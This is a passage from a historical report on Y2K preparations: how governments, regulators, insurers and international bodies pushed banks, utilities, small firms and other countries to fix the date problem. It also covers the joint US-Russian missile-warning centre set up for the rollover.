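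Congress also made it harder for businesses to recover lost profits unless their contract allowed it or the failure had damaged their property. It capped punitive damages against small defendants, including organisations with fewer than 50 full-time employees, at $250,000 or three times the compensation awarded, whichever was less. A group of customers could bring a class action over a defective product only if the defect was material for most of them.

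A supplier that expects to pay less for a failure has less reason to prevent it, but several provisions of the Act limited that danger. The Act did not apply to claims for injury or death, so makers of medical devices and safety equipment still faced full liability for those. Courts had to enforce written contracts as they stood, with few exceptions, so a customer who had negotiated a strong warranty kept it. Small firms could avoid a fine for a first violation caused by a Y2K failure only if they had already made a good-faith effort to prevent such failures.

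One less prominent provision gave suppliers an incentive to disclose, which the Disclosure Act had not done. Customers could not recover losses they could reasonably have avoided by using information they had or should have had, including information from the supplier. A manufacturer could therefore reduce its potential liability by publishing a warning and a repair. The provision would have been more valuable in 1997. By July 1999, less than six months remained before 2000, and a customer who learned of a fault that autumn had little time to replace the equipment.

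### Checking whether the answers were true

The US working groups relied mostly on what companies said about themselves. GAO visited a few electric utilities but did not check the survey figures, because there were too many respondents and it had limited access to their data. The food working group's first assessment, in December 1998, called the industry's readiness "encouraging", based on a report that the Department of Agriculture had commissioned from Gartner, a research firm. When a distributors' association surveyed its members that month, every respondent had a Y2K programme, but many expected to finish late and lacked contingency plans.

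The Senate committee complained that the Council's first summary of this work "almost exclusively described the coordination processes" in each sector and contained few figures on readiness. The summary covered which associations were meeting but not how many companies had finished. The complaint was fair, though most surveys had barely started. The second summary, in April, gave more information about conditions in each sector and reported mixed results.

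Britain relied more on independent checks. Its government had set up Action 2000 as a private company, partly so that businesses would trust it. In 1998 Action 2000 expanded its work to cover the country's essential services. The consultants Ernst & Young first mapped how those services depended on one another, identifying 58 main processes and more than 1,000 subsidiary ones. Action 2000 then brought the providers together in a National Infrastructure Forum. Each of the 25 sectors had a "Responsible Body", often its regulator, which had to commission an independent assessment and disclose the results.

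Action 2000 published the ratings as "traffic lights". Blue, the best rating, meant that the assessors had found no risk of material disruption, and amber was a lower rating. From April 1999 the ratings appeared in national newspaper advertisements. Action 2000 also told companies that it would name any that fell short. According to the UK Government, no company wanted to be the only one in its sector publicly known to be behind.

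In the water industry, for example, the regulator, Ofwat, hired independent engineers to carry out the assessment. They sent out questionnaires, read documents, questioned operating staff, visited sites and watched tests. In October 1998 they rated the whole industry amber. By June 1999 it was all blue, and a follow-up survey in September confirmed the rating.

| | US electricity, early 1999 | UK water |
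|---|---|---|
| Who gathered the information | Industry associations | Independent engineers hired by the regulator |
| What they relied on | Utilities' own answers | Documents, interviews, site visits and tests they watched |
| What the public saw | Percentages for the industry | A colour rating, with a threat to name companies that fell short |

The British method was better at catching companies that wrongly believed they were ready. A survey cannot catch this mistake, because the person filling it in believes it too. But the US utilities do not seem to have exaggerated their readiness, since about half admitted they would miss their industry's deadline. The surveys were good enough to show which parts of the industry were late, and they were much cheaper than sending engineers to 3,200 utilities.

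The British ratings had limits too. The water engineers mainly checked whether companies had sound plans and test methods, but a company with a sound plan could still overlook a faulty controller. Each sector designed its own assessment, although all had to meet a common benchmark. Some ratings also changed quickly. In July 1999, 93% of English local authorities were amber and 6% were blue, yet by October all were blue. Auditors had examined every council and ordered extra audits of 91, so the improvement may well have been real, but the fixed date also put pressure on everyone to give a good final rating. The UK Government, judging its own programme, called the assessment "probably the most rigorous anywhere in the world".

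Information was incomplete even for US nuclear plants, whose regulator could require them to report. GAO's *Y2K Computing Challenge* (October 1999) reported that information was lacking on whether independent reviewers had checked the plants' Y2K testing, and that there was little information about 14 closed plants that still held spent fuel.

### Where the method reached least

The Council's method worked best in industries where a few associations could speak for most companies and had their trust, and poorly for services run by thousands of local bodies. In early 1999 the US Fire Administration was surveying 4,300 emergency call centres, and fewer than 10% had replied. Just over 100 of more than 6,000 organisations attended the public transport association's Y2K workshop that January. Foreign suppliers were even harder to reach. The oil and gas working group collected information about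 them but did not plan to publish an assessment of each country, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Status of the Oil and Gas Industries* (1999).

Small firms were the largest gap. Many had no computer staff, and some did not know that their equipment contained a date. A survey by the National Federation of Independent Business, published in January 1999, found that Y2K was not a priority for most owners. Those who had acted had spent very little. Many of the others were in effect choosing "fix on failure", repairing a system only after it failed. That could be sensible for a shop with one computer, but much less so for a small manufacturer whose customers expected parts every day.

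The Council tried to reach these owners through publicity and free help. It launched a National Y2K Action Week for small and medium-sized businesses on the day Clinton signed the Disclosure Act, according to *Statement By President Bill Clinton*. It planned a second for the following spring. The Small Business Administration ran an awareness campaign, and the government's standards institute opened a help centre for technical questions. A free telephone line for consumers had taken more than 100,000 calls by April 1999. Members of Congress proposed government-guaranteed loans and a tax deduction of up to $40,000 for small firms' repairs. Unlike NERC's surveys of the electricity industry, these measures gave the Council no regular way to find out what firms had done.

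Action 2000 put more effort into the same problem. It concentrated on about 250,000 companies with 10 to 249 employees, which produced around 30% of Britain's national income. Working through national trade associations proved slow, so it hired regional managers. In Devon and Cornwall, where hotels and caterers were behind, a local manager worked with business groups and councils and set up workshops at which larger companies advised smaller ones. The government also paid for a £26 million training scheme. Few firms signed up while there was a nominal fee, but the scheme trained more than 44,000 people after it became free.

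The UK Government reported that 86% of Britain's small and medium-sized firms were "on course/complete" by October 1999, compared with 99% of the largest listed companies. Elsewhere in the same document, it says that 86% "achieved Year 2000 readiness", but the "on course/complete" category also included firms that had not finished.

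## Compelling action: what regulators required of banks, brokers, utilities and others

Where persuasion failed, the alternative was to order companies to act. In its final report, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded that there was too little time for top-down regulation "except within the existing framework of highly regulated industries". It gave finance as an example of a highly regulated industry and small chemical producers as an example of businesses outside that framework.

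A regulator may be able to make a company report on its repairs, make it carry them out, or shut it down. Bank supervisors could do all three. Other regulators could do only some of them, or had powers that would have caused the disruption they wanted to prevent if used.

### Bank supervisors

The five federal agencies that supervise banks, savings institutions and credit unions set common standards through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). In June 1996 the FFIEC "strongly encouraged" institutions to list their core computer functions and to be testing by the end of 1998. It issued more guidance in May and December 1997. GAO told Congress in February 1998 that some guidance had come too late for banks to use in their plans, and that examiners were reporting too little about individual banks.

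On 15 October 1998, four of the agencies turned this advice into standards they could enforce. The "should's" had become "shall's", as a law firm's article on Mondaq (1999) put it. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Year 2000 Standards for Safety and Soundness* (1999), set these dates for mission-critical systems:

| Date | What a bank had to do |
|---|---|
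| 31 December 1998 | Substantially finish testing the systems it controlled |
| 1 January 1999 | Start testing systems that outside suppliers controlled |
| 31 March 1999 | Substantially finish those tests, and start testing with partners such as other banks and clearing houses |
| 30 June 1999 | Finish all testing |

A bank that ran purchased software on its own computers had to meet the December date, even if only the vendor could repair the program. Someone independent of the work had to help check the test results. Managers had to report progress to the board in writing at least every quarter. A bank that fell behind also had to choose a fallback, such as another supplier, and set a deadline for starting the switch.

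The agencies issued guidelines rather than a regulation so that they could decide case by case what to do about a bank that fell short. With a regulation, the law would have obliged them to demand a corrective plan from every bank that broke it. If an agency did ask for a plan, the bank normally had 30 days to submit one. If the bank submitted no acceptable plan, or failed to carry it out, the agency could issue an order that a federal court would enforce without a prior administrative hearing, and could fine the bank for violating that order.

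The timing supports the Senate committee's view. These agencies already had legal powers and examiners, yet they took 28 months to move from their first advice to enforceable standards. It would have taken longer if they had not put the interim version into force on the day they published it. The final version appeared on 29 November 1999, five months after the last deadline it set. A new regulator starting in 1998 would also have needed a law and staff.

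### What the examinations found

Examiners visited each bank and rated it satisfactory, needs improvement or unsatisfactory. A satisfactory bank had only minor weaknesses, which it could correct within its existing project. An unsatisfactory bank was seriously behind, and its directors did not understand what the date change could do to it. Tanoue (1999), who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), reported the results in *Status of Year 2000 Progress in the Banking and Financial Services Sector*. At the end of March 1999, 10,042 of the 10,379 insured institutions (96.8%) were satisfactory, 313 needed improvement and 24 were unsatisfactory.

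Many banks rated satisfactory still had work to finish, because the rating meant that a bank was on course. Hawke (1999), the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, told Congress that 97% of them were rated satisfactory at the end of 1998, when only about 75% had fully tested their internal systems. By the end of March 1999, 95% had done so, but about a quarter missed the March deadline for testing with outside suppliers.

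Part of the gap arose because supervisors had not defined "substantially". For the June deadline, Hawke's office told examiners that "substantially" meant finishing within two weeks of the date, and that they should generally mark down any bank that took longer. The loose wording also helps explain how Weiss Ratings, a private firm, could report that about a third of the banks and savings institutions answering its survey had missed a deadline. Hawke replied that private ratings based on limited information could be misleading and unfair to banks.

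Supervisors corrected most laggards without a formal order. By the end of March 1999 the FDIC had completed 552 corrective actions:

- 379 resolutions in which a bank's own board committed itself to act
- 141 memoranda of understanding between the bank and the FDIC
- 22 demands for a corrective plan under the law behind the guidelines
- 10 cease-and-desist orders

The first two kinds, which are informal, made up 94% of the total. Hawke's office had a similar pattern, with 353 supervisory directives, 28 negotiated agreements and orders, and one safety-and-soundness order. It had also started the process of issuing safety-and-soundness orders against 53 banks. By April only 18 of the directives were still outstanding.

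The formal cases were few, but other banks could learn from them because the law required supervisors to publish formal orders, though it kept examination ratings confidential. In December 1998 the Federal Reserve issued a cease-and-desist order against the Zia New Mexico Bank in the small town of Tucumcari. Mondaq's *Year 2000 Bank Examinations The Regulators Have Arrived* drew lessons for all banks from that order and one other. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve also issued coordinated orders against the Putnam-Greene Financial Corporation for inadequate preparation.

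Of the 552 institutions the FDIC had acted against, 488 had a satisfactory rating by the end of March. Some would have caught up anyway, and the FDIC gave the ratings itself. Its inspector general reviewed a selection of the examinations and considered the programme effective overall, but found exceptions. The FDIC tightened its instructions to examiners in April 1999, and from then on it would generally seek a formal plan or a cease-and-desist order for any bank rated below satisfactory.

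### Examining the suppliers

The supervisors also examined the companies that sold software and data processing to banks. Virtually every bank relied on them for at least some processing, so one faulty product could have disabled many banks at once, and no bank could have prevented this by repairing its own code.

By the end of March 1999 the agencies had rated 256 of these suppliers, finding 249 satisfactory, seven in need of improvement and none unsatisfactory. Examiners contacted each one every three months, whatever its rating, and the agencies gave the results to the banks that used that supplier. The FDIC took action against 13 suppliers, of which eight later became satisfactory and one was sold. Hawke's office also looked at whether the sound suppliers had room to take on customers from any that failed.

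Examining banks' technology suppliers was probably the most efficient part of the programme, because a single examination protected every bank that used the product. It also made banks' own work easier, since a small bank could hardly inspect a national data processor itself.

The effort took up examiners' time. In September 1998 GAO said the supervisors had a limited number of examiners to cover more than 22,000 institutions, service providers and software vendors. The agencies agreed in April 1999 to lend one another staff if Y2K required it, according to the FFIEC's *Annual Report 1999* (2000). GAO's *Electronic Banking* later found that supervisors had carried out few examinations of internet banking, partly, they said, because they had moved examiners to Y2K.

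### Public companies and brokers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could require a publicly traded company to tell investors about a serious risk, but it could not order a manufacturer to repair its computers. At a Senate hearing in July 1997, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt argued that existing disclosure law was sufficient and that the market would punish an unprepared company more severely than any regulator could. Senator Christopher Dodd objected that the damage might already be done by the time the market reacted.

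In November 1997 Senator Bennett introduced a bill that would have made the SEC require specific Y2K disclosures. The SEC asked for a chance to solve the problem without new legislation, and the Senate committee credited the threat of the bill with making the SEC try harder. But in April 1998 a research firm surveyed the 250 largest public companies and found that nearly half had still disclosed nothing, or too little to show how their repairs were going.

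The SEC then issued new guidance telling companies to judge whether Y2K was serious enough to disclose by considering what would happen if they failed to finish the repairs. Some had looked only at the cost of repairs. A company with $1 billion in sales could call a $2 million repair cost trivial, even if an unrepaired billing system would have stopped it from collecting any money.

Even so, 10% of 15,000 companies still did not disclose their Y2K costs in the third quarter of 1998, according to the Senate committee. Companies had told Senate staff off the record that they would rather pay an SEC fine than see their share price fall. Levitt had been right that investors would punish companies more harshly than the SEC would, but this gave companies that were behind on Y2K work a strong reason to hide it.

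The SEC had more control over broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. They must register with the SEC to do business, and it can set operating standards and suspend firms that break its rules. The SEC required broker-dealers to report their Y2K readiness and took enforcement action against those that didn't. A firm that was behind in its preparations could avoid such a case by reporting that honestly. These cases suited the SEC's purpose better than fines for vague statements to investors, because the SEC first needed to know which firms to worry about.

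No broker could test a trade alone, because each trade passes through another broker, an exchange and the organisations that settle payment. The Securities Industry Association, a trade body, therefore held a rehearsal in July 1998 and organised tests for the whole industry in 1999. In the rehearsal, 28 securities firms and 13 exchanges moved their clocks past the end of 1999 and processed a complete cycle of trades. The results were generally positive, but the Senate committee wanted many more firms to take part, since the rehearsal provided no evidence about firms that had not joined it.

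Tests among brokers and exchanges could also have missed a fault at a data supplier, like one that occurred in January 1999. An old program at a company that supplied data to fund managers read the "9" in the new year as the end of a file. It left out the January figures and gave a wrong value for the S&P 500, a leading share index. Some customers did not hear about the error for three weeks.

### Nuclear plants, aviation, medical devices and telephones

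Outside finance, regulators' powers were mostly about safety. They could act against a dangerous reactor, aircraft or device, but they had less control over a fault that would only stop a service.

| Regulator and industry | Demand a report? | Demand a repair? | Order a shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervisors: banks | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a last resort |
| SEC: public companies | Yes, to investors | No | No |
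| SEC: broker-dealers | Yes | Yes, through operating standards | Yes, by suspending registration |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission: reactors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FAA: airlines and aircraft | Yes | Yes, for safety | Yes |
| Food and Drug Administration: medical devices | No general Y2K report | Yes, for a dangerous device | Could order a recall |
| Federal Communications Commission: telephone carriers | Yes | Yes, but only after a hearing | Of no practical use |

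The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed every reactor, so it could demand written answers, order changes and suspend a licence. Shutting down a plant whose Y2K readiness was in doubt would have reduced the danger from its controls, but also removed a source of electricity on the night when other power stations might fail. The commission's power to demand answers did not guarantee that they would be complete, and GAO found gaps in October 1999.

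The FAA could order aircraft repairs and ground an airline it considered unsafe. But it also ran air traffic control, whose computers were among the government's most worrying. It could not usefully penalize itself, so pressure to fix those systems had to come from Koskinen, Congress and the auditors. The FAA's rules for airports covered safety but left out much of what passengers rely on, and in February 1999 the Senate committee judged that the country's 670 airports had, on average, started Y2K work too late.

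The Food and Drug Administration could order the recall of a device that was likely to cause serious harm, but it first had to learn which devices had the fault, and it had no general power to make every manufacturer tell it. It relied on voluntary answers, which many manufacturers were slow to give, and published them on a website with links to the manufacturers' own statements. It also did not regulate how hospitals tested equipment they already owned. A research firm's survey cited by the Senate committee found that 64% of hospitals had no plans to test their Y2K repairs.

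An industry could prepare well without a strong regulator compelling it, as the telephone companies did. The Federal Communications Commission could require carriers to report and, after a hearing, to provide adequate facilities, though states regulated local service. It could not sensibly shut down a network, because that would cut off the customers it wanted to protect. By February 1999 the industry had spent billions of dollars, tested more than 80% of the public network's systems and organised trials to check that different companies' equipment worked together. It expected 99% of telephone lines to be ready by the autumn. Electric utilities had also made progress through a voluntary programme.

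### Small chemical plants

A controller failure at a chemical plant can injure people nearby, yet no agency had a programme to check small producers' Y2K repairs. In December 1998, at the Senate committee's request, the Chemical Safety Board held a workshop on the danger. The board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, can recommend changes but cannot order a plant to make them.

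In March 1999 the board said that large companies had the problem under control but warned that progress was uncertain at as many as 200,000 small and medium-sized ones. CNNfn's *Chemical outfits face Y2K* (1999) reported the board's estimate that almost 85 million Americans lived, worked or played within five miles of a site handling highly hazardous chemicals. Chemical accidents had averaged 60,000 a year since 1987.

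Small producers were still subject to some regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had rules on preventing chemical accidents, and many plants had to file risk management plans by June 1999. But neither agency's process safety rules mentioned Y2K, so a plant could file its plan without saying whether anyone had checked its controllers. Adding a Y2K question to the plans would have taken little effort and got answers from those plants, although someone would still have had to check the answers.

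The Senate committee held a field hearing on the chemical industry in New Jersey in May 1999, where Frodyma (1999) described OSHA's efforts to protect chemical workers. Meanwhile, a safety centre at Texas A&M University surveyed firms with 200 or fewer employees in several states. EHS Today's *Study* reported that the results appeared to confirm the worst fears about small plants. By then the government had identified the gap but had not assigned any inspectors to close it.

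### Pressure from insurers and lenders

Insurers could in principle have done some of a regulator's work by refusing to cover companies that had not made repairs. The Senate's Subcommittee on Financial Services and Technology heard in October 1997 that reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, were already excluding Y2K liability from their contracts. Ordinary property and liability insurers were much slower to take Y2K into account because they were competing hard for customers.

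Some insurers also sold special Y2K cover but required an audit before issuing it. In *The Untold Story of Risk and Insurance*, James (2025) described this market from experience as an insurance adviser. American International Group (AIG) began selling a policy in early 1997. Premiums were high, and one customer, Fidelity, paid $75 million for $100 million of cover, although some policies returned part of the premium if losses were low. AIG had withdrawn its policy by August 1998 because the companies still asking for it, whom one of its executives called "desperate people," were the ones most likely to claim.

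These policies could have little effect on small firms because premiums ran to six figures or more. Only large companies bought them, and those companies were usually well advanced already. An exclusion could reach a small firm and give its owner a reason to prevent an uninsured loss. But an insurer could exclude the risk without visiting the plant, and an owner who had never heard of the fault might not notice a new clause in the policy. The coverage of older policies was also uncertain. An "all risks" policy might have covered Y2K losses unless it specifically excluded them.

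Banks were better placed to put pressure on small firms, because their supervisors required them to assess whether important customers were ready. Even a borrower that no regulator had power over might have to answer its bank's questions about Y2K. In February 1999, however, the Senate committee knew of no bank that had refused or downgraded a loan because of a borrower's Y2K readiness.

### Were the regulated sectors readier?

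In February 1999 the Senate committee ranked banking, investment services and insurance, all of which it described as heavily regulated, furthest ahead on Y2K preparation. It listed health care, oil, farming, food processing and construction among those behind. After the rollover, *Special Report on FDIC's Year 2000 Efforts*, by the FDIC's deputy inspector general, Switzer, credited the agency's vigorous action for its successful transition.

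The ranking alone does not prove that regulation made the difference. Banks had money, and a bank that cannot calculate its customers' balances can hardly do business. Large banks had started well before other industries, and Citicorp alone planned to spend $600 million. Insurance makes it harder to give regulators all the credit. Insurance companies were ahead even though the title of a March 1999 GAO statement, listed by LegiStorm, called their regulators "less active in encouraging and validating" readiness.

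Small banks provide a better test, since they did not have Citicorp's budget. In the first quarter of 1999, examiners rated 97% of national banks with less than $100 million in assets as satisfactory, compared with 88% of those with more than $1 billion. One survey of small businesses generally found that more than 40% did not plan to take any action. The ratings and the survey measure different things, and even a small bank depends on its computers more than most shops do. Many small banks also bought their software from suppliers that the supervisors had examined. Still, the difference is too large for money to explain, and it suggests that regular visits from examiners got small banks to do work that many other small firms did not plan to do.

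## Coordinating between countries

American supervisors could examine every bank in the United States but not the foreign banks those banks traded with. No international body could make a state repair its computers or report its progress. Yet a phone call, a payment or a flight could fail because of a computer fault in another country, so governments needed a way to learn about each other's repairs and speed them up.

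### From a World Bank programme to two UN meetings

The World Bank started its Y2K outreach in 1997 through infoDev, a technology programme. Between June and October 1998 it held seminars for senior officials in developing countries, and it offered those countries grants and a tool kit for running a national programme. Britain pledged $16.7 million to the Bank for this work. The United Nations passed a resolution in June 1998 encouraging countries to cooperate.

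On 11 December 1998 the UN hosted its first meeting of national Y2K coordinators in New York. The World Bank offered to pay the travel costs of coordinators from poor countries, partly to encourage governments to appoint one. Koskinen used a similar method with the American states. About 120 countries sent delegates, and he later told Congress that "probably half" of them weren't sure why they were there.

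Many governments had barely started preparing for Y2K. The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* cited a Reuters report that only six of roughly four dozen countries in sub-Saharan Africa had national programmes. Italy had only just begun its programme, and a minister apologised for the delay.

More than 170 countries attended the second meeting, in June 1999. By then nearly all of them had mounted a serious national effort, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The meetings don't account for all of this progress, since the deadline was also six months closer, but they did give each government a named official whom others could contact.

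### How the IY2KCC worked without authority

Delegates at the December meeting saw the need for a body to connect the many separate efforts already under way. The IY2KCC opened in Washington in February 1999 with World Bank money and in-kind help from several governments. Its director, Bruce McConnell, had been an information technology expert at the White House. A steering committee of 11 countries oversaw it, according to *Koskinen Remarks to APEC Y2K Symposium*.

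The centre worked under the auspices of a UN working group but was never officially part of the UN or the World Bank. In its final report, the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) explained that this arrangement gave it official standing without the delays of a more formal status. The centre's staff could deal directly with a country's coordinator in the name of both institutions. They could not give the coordinator orders, and only formal institutions could approve large sums of money. Late in 1999, people working on Y2K began "pushing on any open door", which meant asking an institution for help once and going elsewhere if it showed little interest.

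The centre mostly passed on information. It sent an electronic bulletin about every ten days to more than 400 people in over 170 countries, and helped to organise 45 conferences in eight regions. Countries that started late gained the most from this. Engineers who began early had to search whole power stations and telephone systems for embedded systems with the fault, and they found serious risks in only a few situations. Engineers who started later could go straight to the equipment already identified as a risk.

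Repairs to business software also became cheaper. In 1996 experts put the cost at $1 to $2 per line of code and expected it to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, automated tools cut it to a few cents. At three cents a line, repairing a 300,000-line program would cost $9,000 rather than at least $300,000. Software companies deserve more credit for this than the IY2KCC, though its bulletins helped late starters learn about such tools.

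Rich countries gave more than $100 million in direct Y2K aid, and the World Bank lent another $169 million. This was far less than the $200 billion that the IY2KCC estimated private organisations had spent worldwide. The IY2KCC linked the main donor countries with the UN's emergency coordinator and the International Monetary Fund, so that they could help any country that could not cope alone.

For the rollover, the centre built a website called the Global Status Watch, on which national coordinators reported the condition of their main services in a standard format. 159 countries took part. The date fault would occur at local midnight, and New Zealand, 13 hours ahead of Greenwich, would be the first industrialised country to reach 2000. *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000* reported that the planners hoped this lead would help other countries deal with any failure that appeared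 there first.

### Banks and their supervisors

Finance had one of the strongest international networks. On 8 April 1998 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, hosted a meeting of more than 200 senior executives from 52 countries (BIS, *Global Round Table on the Year 2000*, 1998). Four international committees, covering banking, payment systems, insurance and securities, sponsored the meeting and agreed there to create the Joint Year 2000 Council (BIS, *Joint Year 2000 Council*). A speech in BIS Review (1998) described the meeting as the largest gathering of regulators and supervisors that any single organisation had achieved.

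The Joint Year 2000 Council had no power over any bank, but many of the supervisors it reached did, and they could order banks in their own countries to use methods agreed internationally. The council's first chairman, Ernest Patrikis of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also tried to pressure industries that its members did not supervise. Foreign telephone and power companies could post their Y2K status on the council's website. According to Computerworld, Patrikis said that if an important company had posted nothing, its customers should assume that it might have problems and plan around it.

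Large banks and securities firms formed a private counterpart, the Global 2000 Coordinating Group, after finding that they were all asking the same questions. Its first task was to identify cities, countries and firms that mattered to world markets and looked vulnerable, according to The Independent. It then surveyed countries and planned to give the results to the UN and officials in each country. American Banker reported that the group also published a self-assessment form for firms and urged governments to announce early which public holidays they would declare around New Year.

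Custody 2000, a partner organisation, reduced the amount of testing that custodian banks had to do. These banks hold shares and bonds for investors, and in each foreign market they use a local bank, or sub-custodian. Normally every custodian would test its link with every local bank. IPE, a pensions magazine, explained that Custody 2000's 37 members agreed on a standard test and accepted one custodian's result on behalf of the others. If ten custodians used the same local bank, only one of them had to test it. The shared test could show that the local bank was ready, but each custodian still had to check its own software.

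Standards still varied between countries despite these networks. In April 1999 GAO reported that regulators in France, Germany, Japan, Korea and the United Kingdom were assessing their institutions, but generally less extensively than American regulators. A Bank of Japan survey had found that most Japanese banks had neither made contingency plans nor checked whether their customers had a Y2K problem.

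### Airlines and airports

An airline depends on airports and air traffic controllers in every country it flies to or over, but its own government regulates only some of them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency whose members are governments, worked on Y2K with the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines. ICAO provided authority and IATA provided resources, the same division between public and private bodies as in finance.

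The IY2KCC credited the two with a "glitch-free date change", which was a slight overstatement. The Senate committee reported that, in the United States, a system that warns pilots of dangerous changes in wind failed at eight sites and a weather display had a fault. Staff fixed both quickly.

Many organisations in the two sectors did not share their detailed databases on products or organisations with outsiders. The IY2KCC found that test results for particular medical devices helped the people who had access to them. Private assessments of whole organisations, such as airports, were usually no better than public information and were sometimes worse.

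### Watching for false missile warnings

Russia and the United States each kept about 3,000 nuclear weapons on high alert. Officials in both countries said that the date fault could not by itself launch a missile. They worried more about early-warning systems, which use satellites, radars and computers to detect an attack. A leader who received a warning would have six to ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000).

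Missile warning systems had given false alarms before Y2K. In 1983 a Soviet satellite registered sunlight reflected from clouds as five American missiles, and a lieutenant colonel correctly judged the alarm false. In 1995 a research rocket launched from Norway looked like a submarine-launched nuclear missile on Russian radar. The United States had a false alarm after someone loaded a training tape into a warning computer. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) describes how missile crews prepared to launch before leaders checked the raw satellite data and found the mistake.

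The American system could check a warning first with infrared sensors in space and then with radar on the ground. Steinbruner's *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* explains that the system Russia inherited from the Soviet Union could not continuously watch every route of attack by even one method. Russian officers were therefore less able to tell a computer fault from an attack. John Hamre, the US deputy defense secretary, told Congress in early 1999 that Russian screens "could go blank", according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia form Y2K nuke center* (1999).

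Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed in September 1998 to share information about missile launches through a permanent centre in Russia, but it could not be ready before 2000. The United States proposed a temporary centre in Colorado, and Russia accepted in February 1999 (Garamone 1999, *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center*, Pentagon press service). That spring Russia broke off the talks in protest at NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The two defence ministers signed an agreement on 13 September, and their staffs settled the details in October.

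The United States paid for the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability, which occupied a room at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs. Government Executive's *U.S., Russia agree to form Y2K early warning center* (1999) reported that officials expected it to cost about $8 million, while the Los Angeles Times later gave a figure of $4.5 million. According to Steinbruner, eighteen Russian officers worked there from 21 December to 16 January. The centre ran around the clock from 30 December, and each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators.

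The crews watched data from the main American warning post at nearby Cheyenne Mountain. They saw processed reports rather than raw sensor readings, and only for missiles with a range of at least 500 kilometres. For each launch, the two sides had agreed to share seven facts:

- the time of liftoff
- the starting point
- the direction of flight
- the time of impact
- the place of impact
- the type of booster rocket
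- whether there was one missile or several

If a launch appeared on the screens, the officers would consult each other and the Russians would call Moscow on a secure line. If Russia's system went blank or reported an attack, commanders in Moscow could call the center and ask what the American sensors showed. American officials had also wanted the screens to show Russian data. Russia refused to reveal the strengths and weaknesses of its system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*, though its officers could pass on information by voice.

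General Richard Myers, who led US Space Command, said in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) that the arrangement was "working very, very well". But the rollover caused no false alarm, so the officers never had to persuade Moscow to disregard one. Had one occurred, Russian commanders would have had to trust American data about whether the United States was attacking them. That would have been hardest when relations were tense, which was also when a false alarm was most dangerous.

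Steinbruner raised a related objection to the permanent centre that the two countries agreed in June 2000 to build in Moscow. The centre would share nearly the same seven facts, and he thought these were too crude. For example, commanders would learn whether several missiles were coming, but not how many or exactly where they would land. The project stalled after George W. Bush became president in January 2001.

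### Why states cooperated

The IY2KCC gave two reasons why countries cooperated. Y2K threatened all of them, so each had a reason to copy methods that worked elsewhere. They also depended on one another, so they had an interest in helping their neighbours finish.

Bosch (2017), in *The Y2K Issue and Implications for Future International Cooperation*, adds that governments, companies and international organisations cooperated despite quite different motives and the conflicts in Kosovo and Kashmir. Bosch was one of four independent reviewers of the IY2KCC's final report.

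The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because almost every country had both reasons at once. The missile-warning centre suggests that the two reasons were not always enough. Russia and the United States faced the same date, and each depended on the other not to make a fatal mistake. Russia still withdrew for several months over Kosovo, and it never shared its electronic data.

States shared methods more easily than bad news about themselves, probably because methods revealed less that could hurt them. A government lost nothing by explaining how it had tested a telephone exchange, and it gained nothing if a rival's exchange failed. Warning data would have shown an adversary the gaps in Russia's coverage. The risk of sharing readiness reports fell between the two, because a country that admitted it was behind might frighten away investors and tourists.

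### National reports against outside forecasts

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem tried to assess other countries' readiness in early 1999. The State Department had surveyed 260 posts abroad, but most government and international sources hesitated to give details about particular countries. The least prepared countries often relied on foreign investment, and a panic could have caused a weak economy to collapse.

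Private consultants published conflicting country rankings, and most would not reveal the client data behind them. Howard Rubin, a computer scientist at Hunter College, scored each country's progress against its schedule, with 1.00 meaning on time. Gartner sorted countries into four tiers and expected at least one mission-critical failure at 15% of companies and government agencies in the first tier and 66% in the fourth.

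| Country | Rubin's score | Gartner's tier |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.85 | Third |
| Germany | 0.84 | Third |
| Belgium | 0.84 | First |
| Russia | 0.83 | Fourth |
| Australia | 0.81 | First |

Rubin placed Russia slightly ahead of Australia, while Gartner placed Australia in its best group and Russia in its worst. The Senate committee said it read such forecasts "with some skepticism".

After the rollover, the International Y2K Cooperation Center said that national coordinators had "almost invariably" predicted the outcome better than outsiders, many of whom had dismissed the coordinators' statements as self-serving. The center argued that coordinators had good reason to be cautious, because they would have to answer for a false assurance within months. They also knew more than outsiders. When outsiders worried about Russian gas supplies, a Finnish gas company that depended entirely on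 Russian gas said publicly that the supply was safe, and it was right.

The claim holds up well for serious disruption. Coordinators could not have hidden a national power cut, and none occurred. But the outsiders' error was partly due to timing. Gartner made its estimates in the third quarter of 1998, and the Senate committee later thought observers had underestimated how much repair work countries did in the last two months of 1999. The IY2KCC itself acknowledged that public information was often weeks or months old.

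A coordinator's forecast could also be right for reasons other than good repairs. Some countries had few automated services. Others set their clocks back, or ran equipment by hand with extra staff. The Senate committee admitted afterwards that outsiders knew little about how far other countries had automated their electricity or telephones. Without that knowledge, they could not predict what would stop working from a list of unrepaired systems. The IY2KCC made a similar point about embedded systems, where a "failure" often meant that managers lost some information while the service continued.

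Even the IY2KCC was too pessimistic about some risks. In December 1999 it correctly expected few serious failures in energy, finance or transport, but it warned of a medium to high risk to public health and safety, especially in developing countries (Scoop, *Y2K Will Have Only 'Moderate' Impact*).

The claim is much weaker for minor failures, because the coordinators who made the predictions also reported the results. On the IY2KCC's website, 32 countries reported no incidents. They included Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada and Germany, where, according to the Senate committee, reliable news services had found many incidents.

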